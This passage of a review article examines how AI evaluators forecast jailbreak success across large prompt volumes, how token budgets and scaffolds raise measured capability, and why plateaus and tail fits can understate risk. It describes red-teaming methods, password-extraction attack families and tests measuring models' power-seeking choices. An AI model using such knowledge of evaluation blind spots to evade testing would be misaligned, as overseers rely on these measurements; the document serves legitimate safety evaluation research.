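| 2 | 0.8% | −1.574 | 2 in 1,000 | −6.215 |
| 3 | 0.5% | −1.667 | 3 in 1,000 | −5.809 |
| 4 | 0.3% | −1.759 | 4 in 1,000 | −5.521 |
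| 5 | 0.25% | −1.790 | 5 in 1,000 | −5.298 |

Regressing the last column on the scores gives a = −3.69 and b = −11.98. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so Q is −0.125 and the best prompt is forecast to work 32% of the time, even though no test prompt worked more than 2% of the time. The same line gives 12% for 10,000 prompts and 54% for a million.

The forecast depends heavily on the highest scores in the sample. If the best test prompt had worked 1% of the time instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 15%, and at 5% it would be 69%. Fitting to ten scores makes the forecast steadier, but it still depends partly on chance.

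The 32% is also not an upper limit, even if the line is exactly right. The chance that all n prompts fall below Q(n) is (1 − 1/n)^n, or roughly 37%, so the best of them exceeds it about 63% of the time. To find a value that the best prompt will exceed only 5% of the time, the tester has to read the line at about 20 times as many prompts. In the example this gives 60%, which doesn't yet allow for error in the line.

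A deployment can be unsafe even when the maximum success probability across prompts is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, trying each once gives an 86% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues call this probability the *aggregate risk* and forecast it separately from the maximum. They also forecast the share of prompts whose success probability exceeds a given threshold.

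### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used 19 questions about dangerous substances. For each question, a model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues split these prompts into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, then compared forecasts based on the test sets with results from the deployment sets for four Claude models from 2024. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and measured how often it chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in two-option questions.

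Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not only the highest. The errors below are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual values, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Later prompts | Error, tail method | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one exact harmful text | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
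| Chance of at least one such text | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The tail method beat the baseline on all four, but an error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 with a larger test of 1,000 prompts. The absolute errors were all below two percentage points, but mainly because the probability of any one exact text is tiny.

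The misaligned choices look much easier to forecast, partly because some instructions had already produced high probabilities in the test. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions.

The tail method underestimated the highest probability of the harmful text 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. But even the exact Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, so the tail method is more cautious than the comparison with 50% suggests. It still provides a forecast rather than a bound, because about a third of the results were worse than predicted.

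A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by counting any answer that contained a key piece of information. It used 10,000 prompts per setting and usually 100 sampled answers per prompt. The forecast's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the best later prompt would match the best test prompt. When no test prompt worked more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

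Sampling adds an error that this comparison can't detect. If 1,000 prompts each have a true success probability of 1%, and the tester samples 100 answers to each, the luckiest prompt will usually appear to work 5% or 6% of the time. The fitted line then rises even though the true maximum stays at 1%. The later prompts' probabilities were estimated with the same kind of sampling, so they contain the same error.

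Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts add up to a million answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for the first step by using importance sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, a number that would give plain sampling only about a 5% chance of finding even one success.

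### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method independently and analysed its errors. Part of the error is noise that would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight, and on average it raises the forecast. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but averaged on a logarithmic scale it is about a 1-in-1,780 score. When the method fits ten scores and forecasts the highest score from 100 times as many prompts as were tested, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 460 times as many. This error is on the safe side, but its size depends on the set-up, so it is a poor substitute for a deliberate margin.

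Curvature makes the line's forecast of the maximum too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, as in the normal example, and too low if the tail is heavier.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than anything else. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 later prompts will almost certainly contain several. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and even a perfect fit to them doesn't show that it will predict the rare ones. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecaster can predict scores on rare inputs from scores on common ones if the common scores carry little information about the rare ones. They propose fine-tuning the model until its tail becomes predictable, but this changes the model being measured.

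A test of the method on real prompts used 85,601 that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of the eleven open models tested, the forecast was too low at one or more counts of later prompts. At the count where each model's shortfall was largest, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no consistent trend by model size.

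These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample, too large a share to represent the tail well. Larger tests still produced errors. For a similar offensive-word score on one small model, forecasts for ten times as many later prompts as test prompts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. So a tester can't assume that the method will err in the same direction on the next set of prompts.

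### Prompts from a different source

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. They suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that people may use a new model in new ways and that attackers may adapt to it. In the worked example, the 32% applies to 100,000 prompts written without knowing which earlier ones nearly worked. Users who share their best prompts and improve on them are no longer drawing from the same distribution.

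Schwarzer and Niekum prove that overall similarity between the test prompts and later users' prompts is not enough to make the forecast reliable. Suppose later users send a million prompts, including an average of two expert attacks of a kind absent from the source of the test prompts. Standard measures of the difference between the two distributions would be close to zero. Yet there is an 86% chance that users send at least one such attack, and it can be arbitrarily more effective than the forecast.

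They also tested a shift in practice, using a small model instructed never to reveal a password. When the test prompts came only from the mildest of five attack families and the later prompts came from the other four, the forecast's squared error rose more than fourfold, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the regular scaling may reflect the harmfulness of the prompts in a dataset more than the variation in the model's outputs in a given situation. Jones and colleagues provide some support for this with an experiment in which two models wrote attacks on the same target. In the example they show, one model's prompts were more effective and improved faster as the number of prompts grew. The fitted line therefore applies only to a particular combination of target model and prompt source,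 and a tester who changes the source needs to fit a new line.

The length of the extrapolation is a further risk. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten and argue that billions of prompts would need "only slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six powers of ten, over which curvature and rare kinds of prompt could cause much larger errors.

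### Searching for the worst prompt

An evaluator can search for a prompt that works instead of sampling prompts passively. An algorithm adjusts the wording step by step to raise the success probability. The evaluator then doesn't need a straight tail or test prompts that resemble later ones, but must assume that the search is at least as good as anything users will do.

Jones and colleagues note that search can overstate or understate the risk. It may find a string of characters so odd that no user would type it, or miss a simple attack because it looked in the wrong place or got stuck. The odd string is irrelevant if the reference actor is an ordinary customer, but highly relevant if the actor is an attacker who can run the same algorithm.

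*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method steers the search towards prompts with more severe results while tracking how probable those prompts are under a stated distribution. The evaluator can then reach rare prompts directly instead of extrapolating to them, and can discount those too improbable to matter. In tests on ten open-weight models and two frontier models, each round of search found more severe behaviour than the last. The result still depends on the stated distribution, so an attack that is very improbable under it will barely count, even if real users send it often.

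## Longer runs and larger token budgets

A larger token budget allows each run to be longer, which repeating an attempt or varying the prompt does not. In a longer run, an agent can read the error messages from a failed approach, change its plan and carry on, sometimes for hours. The tests in AISI's *More compute, more capability* include The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

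Token budgets reach the millions mainly because an agent's scaffold feeds the growing record of commands and results back into the model at each step. The whole record counts toward the budget again each time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents use, on average, 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, mostly because of this repeated input.

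### The cumulative success curve

Evaluators describe the effect of run length with a cumulative success curve. If κ is the number of tokens a run has used when it first succeeds, the curve at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = the share of runs with κ ≤ t

A long run also gives a result for every smaller budget, so the tester doesn't have to repeat the test at each one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used recorded runs this way to simulate a range of token limits. On Intercode, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the rate of new successes slowed sharply after 150,000 tokens, and the great majority of successes came within 2.5 million. The simulation assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, which may be wrong for an agent that can see its remaining budget, as GPT-6 Astra could in the Erdős test.

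The curve can't fall, because it counts a run as successful from its first correct answer onward, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. In runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead of the best one. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

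If a run uses up its budget without succeeding, the tester knows only that κ is larger than the budget. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A statistical fit can include both successful and censored runs. If F(t) is the AI model's probability of success within t tokens, a success at κ contributes the slope of F at κ to the likelihood, and a run that stopped at t without succeeding contributes 1 − F(t). Treating κ as infinite for a censored run would wrongly assume that the run could never have succeeded. Leaving the run out would make the task look quicker than it is, because only the fast successes would remain.

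If every run has the same cap, censoring doesn't distort the curve below it, but it can when runs stop at different points. Suppose three of ten runs succeed within a million tokens, a spending limit stops four others at a million, and the remaining three continue to 5 million, where one succeeds. The plain curve gives a success rate of 40% at 5 million. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard correction, assumes that the four stopped runs would have done as well as the three that continued. It multiplies the two failure rates, 7/10 and 2/3, to get an overall failure rate of 47%, or a success rate of 53%. Without that assumption, the success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all four stopped runs would have failed, to 80%, if all four would have succeeded.

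In practice, spending limits stop some models' runs more often than others'. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of agents on real software vulnerabilities, more than half of the runs by Claude Opus hit the cost cap because Opus costs more per token than the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly with small budgets but could achieve the best results of any model with a large enough one.

Some agents also stop before their time runs out. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), a post by researchers at METR, notes that several models quit after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

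The cumulative curve applies the same cut-off to every run, so a tester can't find it by comparing runs that happened to be long with runs that happened to be short. Hard tasks take more tokens and also fail more often, which can hide any benefit of a larger budget in that comparison. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, coding agents did not succeed more often when they used more tokens.

### What larger budgets added

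McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten runs at every task, five without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the program told the model only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, the program also told the model whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run.

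Models could submit up to 999 answers per run in both conditions. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it. A second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the level typical of published tests to the larger one in the study, with both conditions pooled. The ± figures give the spread across the six models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

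| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
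| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets seem to offer little further gain on either TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, and success was still rising almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled with hardly any effect. The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

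The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor predictor of any one model's gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

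slope at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

McFadyen and colleagues call the curve a plateau if its slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, one success in the second half of the token budget gives a slope of 0.7, which counts as flat, and two give 1.3, which counts as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, one late success gives a slope of 5.5. The label can therefore depend on a single run, and they present the rule only as a descriptive convention.

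By this rule, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, but they had all levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the other test, The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the end of runs of up to 100 million tokens.

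Newer models scored higher at the largest budget on most of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared. The trend was strong on four, weaker on SWE-Bench Pro, and almost absent on HealthBench. But newer models' scores rose clearly more steeply with budget only on the capture-the-flag tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath. Most of their advantage came from solving tasks that older models couldn't, and from solving them more consistently. A small-budget test can therefore understate a new model's ability by more than it understated an older model's, though how much more varies by benchmark.

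### A straight line made of steps

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Results like these form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. The line can be extended to predict success rates at untested budgets, but the trend may not continue there.

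Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), argue that results on individual tasks explain more than the average does. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs for a particular task varies little between successful runs. The success rate on that task therefore stays near zero up to some budget and then climbs over a narrow range. Because this threshold differs between tasks, the average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly.

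Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the agent always solves a task once its budget reaches the task's threshold. The thresholds are 100,000 tokens, 200,000, 400,000 and so on, doubling up to 51.2 million. Each doubling of the budget within that range adds one task, or 10 percentage points, to the score. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens sees seven tasks solved and a score that has risen in a straight line with each doubling. But those results are consistent with any thresholds above 10 million for the other three tasks.

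| Token budget | Thresholds keep doubling | Last three tasks all need 15 million | Last three tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 800,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 6.4 million | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 12.8 million | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 25.6 million | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| 51.2 million | 100% | 100% | 70% |

All three columns agree up to the tester's cap. The line is wrong beyond the last threshold, since one more doubling would take it to 110%. Its slope is the share of tasks whose thresholds fall within each doubling, so it depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. A benchmark designer could make the line steeper by adding medium-length tasks, without changing the agent.

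Because success on each task becomes likely so abruptly as runs get longer, short runs contain few early signs of it. Suppose half of all runs at a task succeed within 10 million tokens. If success were equally likely at every moment, about 7% of runs would succeed within the first million tokens, and 20 runs of that length would have a 75% chance of including at least one success. If instead successes followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 95% of them within a factor of 2.5 of 10 million tokens, practically none would come in the first million, and the task would look the same as an impossible one.

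Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to 20 runs, treated as censored at 1 million tokens, and found that this was enough to tell successive generations of AI models apart. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Its maximum total was 26.75 billion tokens, more than 1,300 times the maximum for the 20 censored runs.

But telling two generations of models apart is easier than forecasting either one's score at 50 million tokens. The newer model may do better on tasks that both can finish within a million tokens, whereas the forecast also depends on tasks that neither can finish within that budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which additional tasks newer models solve. Older models' results are not a reliable minimum either, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks,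 depending on the collection, according to AISI.

An S-shaped curve avoids the straight line's impossible forecasts above 100%. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks on which agents learn by interacting with an environment, and although individual tasks improve in very different ways, the averages closely follow an S-curve in the logarithm of elapsed time. A standard curve of this kind is

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

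where S_max is the eventual ceiling, t_mid is the point at which the curve reaches half of it, and β determines how steep the rise is. The fit gives the tester a number for the ceiling, but early data hardly determine it. Long before t_mid, S(t) is close to S_max × (t/t_mid)^β, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits almost equally well. With β = 1, a curve with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 10 million tokens passes through 4.5% at 1 million tokens. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 20 million passes through 4.8%.

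### One long run or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can give them all to one run or divide them among ten. The results differ because a run builds on its own earlier work but starts without the work done in other runs.

Suppose a task has 100 steps in sequence, and each try at the current step succeeds half the time. The agent needs about 200 tries on average to finish, and 95% of runs need between roughly 172 and 228. A run limited to 250 tries succeeds 99.9% of the time, while a run limited to 150 succeeds about once in 37,000 runs. A thousand of these shorter runs would use 600 times as many tries as the single 250-try run, but would have only a 3% chance of producing at least one success. The relative spread in finishing times also shrinks as the number of steps grows, which is one possible explanation for the narrow thresholds that Jorgensen and colleagues observed.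 They use a similar model, a random walk, for progress on a task.

Independent short attempts behave differently. If each has the same small chance of success, the 95th percentile of the number of attempts needed for a first success is 58 times the 5th percentile. The beta-binomial and power-law forecasts of pass@k apply to repeated attempts of this kind, so a tester can't use them to forecast the result of longer runs.

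Some problems seem to require a minimum amount of reasoning. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Google's Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of a successful plan, regardless of the plan's length. At that rate, a 1,000-step plan would take 47,000 tokens, so a 10,000-token run would be too short to work through it, however many times it was repeated. Gemini's incorrect answers were often near the upper end of the range of lengths it produced.

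McFadyen and colleagues directly compared the two uses of a fixed total. The table gives averages over the six models at each benchmark's largest budget. A task counts as solved if any of the ten short runs solves it. For HealthBench, solving means reaching the median score.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
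| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Starting over loses little on medical and exam questions, because the model doesn't have to build anything. On the other three benchmarks, the agent works with files and programs, and ten runs beat one long run only near the top of the tested budget range, where each of the ten gets about a million tokens. With smaller budgets, splitting the tokens ten ways leaves each run too short. Newer models also gained less from starting over on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten shorter ones, even at the largest budget.

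Starting a new run helps if the agent made a mistake in the first one that it can't undo, but the agent may make the same mistake again. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the vast majority of tasks that failed once failed again unless the agent received a summary of the first run and specific feedback on it.

Continuing a run also yields smaller gains after a while. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with themselves at different budgets on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Keeping the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. The best of 10n attempts beats the best of n others with odds of ten to one, because each of the 11n attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. In the pooled results, every agent's gain from a longer run had dropped below the rate for independent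 attempts by the largest budgets, though the runs were still improving.

An evaluator who wants an upper bound therefore can't choose the better use of tokens in advance. A user may also combine different uses, for example by running several long attempts and continuing the most promising one. McFadyen and colleagues did not test such combinations.

### Human task time and the tokens an agent needs

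Longer tasks take more tokens, and human working time gives a rough idea of how many. For 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is roughly a power law in both collections. By AISI's rule of thumb, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

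AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The rule of thumb implies that 60 times as much human time corresponds to something like 1,000 times as many tokens, which fits the lower exponent only if human time rises as a power of tokens, rather than the reverse. Tokens would then grow faster than human time. The true growth could be faster still, because the plot omits tasks that no agent solved and solutions that would have needed more tokens than the test allowed. The longest tasks are therefore likely to be represented by the solutions that used the fewest tokens.

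If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures this effect with the 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set is 12 hours, according to AISI's earlier post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

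AISI also found that the upward trend in the leading models' horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. It still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to track progress, because without the cap recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what these models can do.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against describing all of this as a benefit of extra compute, since people also need more time for larger tasks. If an agent does a one-hour task for $1 and a ten-hour task for $10, it is completing more work at the same efficiency. Redwood Research would reserve the term "inference scaling" for gains from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. It expects each model to have a range in which cost and task length rise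 together, beyond which additional spending achieves less and less. The charts illustrating this use invented data.

AISI's horizons are consistent with something between the two ranges. Using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long, but equal efficiency would have made it 20 times as long. In Redwood Research's example of poor but still significant returns, eight times the computing doubles the horizon. At that rate, a twentyfold increase would have made it 2.7 times as long.

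The objection matters for economic forecasts, because a company will not pay more for an agent than for a person. But it does not make a small-budget test any safer as a bound on dangerous capability, because a run that stops at 2.5 million tokens still fails a task that needs 30 million. The objection does suggest a way to set budgets. Evaluators could allow each task an amount proportional to what a human expert would cost, instead of the same number of tokens for a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one.

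### What a plateau proves

When success stops rising with the token budget, evaluators would like to treat that level as an upper bound on what the model can do. This usually seemed reasonable for cybersecurity until late 2025. According to AISI, many earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, and a larger budget mostly raised the cost. AISI and the security company Irregular then gave newer models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, and success kept rising. Older models gained less under the same kind of scaffold, so at least part of the difference came from the models.

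AISI also cautions that results from METR suggest the continued rise may not extend to all software tasks. METR's own researchers don't claim to know where the rise ends. They found that a flat curve can mislead when they worked with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. According to joelbkr, a single attempt typically levels off over time, and the team expected the curve for repeated attempts to flatten too, but it kept rising as they collected more data. Agents on RE-Bench can usually see their own scores, so a simple program could start one attempt after another and keep the best result. This would turn the flat curve for one run into the rising one, which means the plateau was a limit of the protocol.

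*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows the same thing with one model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 hard coding tasks. When the best of several independent answers was chosen, the model solved 80% of the tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, so its performance seemed to have levelled off. When it ran its code and revised it in a loop, it solved only 58% with 1,000 tokens but 93% with 5,000. With 20,000, it solved all 15 tasks in two of three repetitions. A tester using only the first method would have put the model's limit about 20 points too low.

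McFadyen and colleagues' plateaus may also come partly from their set-up. Without feedback, the repetition check ended 94% of the FrontierMath runs and all of the HealthBench runs, and few runs on either benchmark used up the budget. Once a run stops, its part of the curve stays flat up to the cap, whatever the model might have done with the remaining tokens. The HealthBench result is evidence that these models ran out of new answers under these instructions, not that 10 million tokens of medical reasoning would be useless. McFadyen and colleagues list a lack of knowledge, the automated grader and the scaffold as possible causes.

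Even a limit in the trained network may not limit what people can get from it. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained models to solve problems within a fixed number of tokens and then tested them on a mathematics competition. One version of Qwen, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, scored 31 points higher than the original model at that length but 25 points lower at 64,000. A trained version of Nemotron levelled off at 49.4%, while the original reached 60.0% with 16,000 tokens. An evaluator who saw only the trained version would find a real plateau, but further training might remove it.

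A curve can also be flat because the benchmark has no tasks of the right length. AISI's horizons imply that a task that takes a human 20 times as long takes an agent about 100 times as many tokens. If a benchmark has many tasks of up to an hour, one 20-hour task and nothing in between, even a perfectly capable agent would show no progress over a hundredfold increase in budget. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. Unless the tasks cover the range of lengths evenly, that check can mistake a gap between task lengths for the model's limit.

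A plateau is best attributed to the combination of model, protocol and tasks. The evidence for a limit in the model itself is stronger if the curve stays flat after the evaluator adds feedback, restarts and better memory, and if other models keep improving on the same tasks under the same protocol. The FrontierMath results partly meet the second condition, since the two oldest models levelled off while newer ones generally kept improving. But that comparison shows only that the older models made worse use of this particular scaffold. Readers often can't make even this comparison from published results. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources that report scores on the seven benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token limit.

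Cost is a weak reason for stopping runs early when the bound has to cover a determined attacker. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If the reference actor could spend $10,000 on one target, the average run used a thousandth of that budget.

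## Stronger scaffolds

Someone with $10,000 to spend on one target could put some of it toward tokens and some toward a programmer to build a better scaffold, with tools, prompts or checking steps that the evaluator never tried. Limits derived from repeated attempts don't account for better scaffolds. Attempts with a fixed set-up are draws from one distribution, so twenty failures are evidence about the twenty-first try. But the scaffolds an evaluator tries are not a random sample of those that people could build, so sampling theory gives no bound on how well the next one would perform.

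Suppose an evaluator builds ten scaffolds and the model can't do a task with any of them. These ten aren't a random sample of possible scaffolds. They probably share one team's habits, and the eleventh may come from someone who has read about the first ten and set out to fix their flaws. Even if they were a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson limit would establish, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 26% of the scaffolds in the sampled population work, and an attacker needs only one. The available evidence therefore consists of measured gains from past improvements, and the evaluator has to judge how well these carry over to a new model, task or design.

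### METR's experiment of 2024

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure such gains. METR ran a series of increasingly elaborate agents, most built on GPT-4, on 195 tasks from 12 families. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, answering hard science questions and estimating unknown quantities. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

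The first agents in the series shared a basic scaffold with a command line and Python, and differed only in how much post-training (training after the initial training on text) OpenAI had given the model. METR then kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and vision. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at each step and a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them.

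| Agent | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without post-training, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 with OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same post-trained model, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. The further 8-point gain from scaffold work was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

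For an upper bound, the lack of significance is little comfort. If the errors in the two success rates were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so the data are compatible with a gain twice as large as the measured one. (Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison might narrow this.)

METR gave several reasons why its figures might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to be of informative difficulty, and it kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. This probably exaggerated the differences between agents of about that ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training, so the 5% may be too low and the gain from post-training too large.

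There are other reasons to think the figures are too low. Dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI trained the model to do, which would leave more easy improvements. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface and skipped some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations of the tasks.

A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. A measured gain therefore depends on the quality of both the starting scaffold and the final one.

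### Scaffolds tuned to a benchmark

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found the much larger gap on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Their scaffold provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Top scaffolds usually allow more computation and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing a test case and trying again. Some of the 29-point gain may therefore not carry over to other kinds of task.

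Because of this gap, Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts of the best scores that AI agents would reach. Both used a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from 17 models run in the researchers' own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best public scores.

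| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation | 90% expected, low elicitation | 90% expected, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The dates are very uncertain. The 95% interval around March 2026, for example, ran from October 2025 to September 2027. If the dates are taken at face value, better scaffolds were worth nearly two years of progress in models on SWE-bench Verified, but only six months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. The gap between a simple scaffold and the best public one reflects work people have already done, so a small gap may mean that little is left to gain, or that few people have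 tried to build better scaffolds.

### Commercial coding agents

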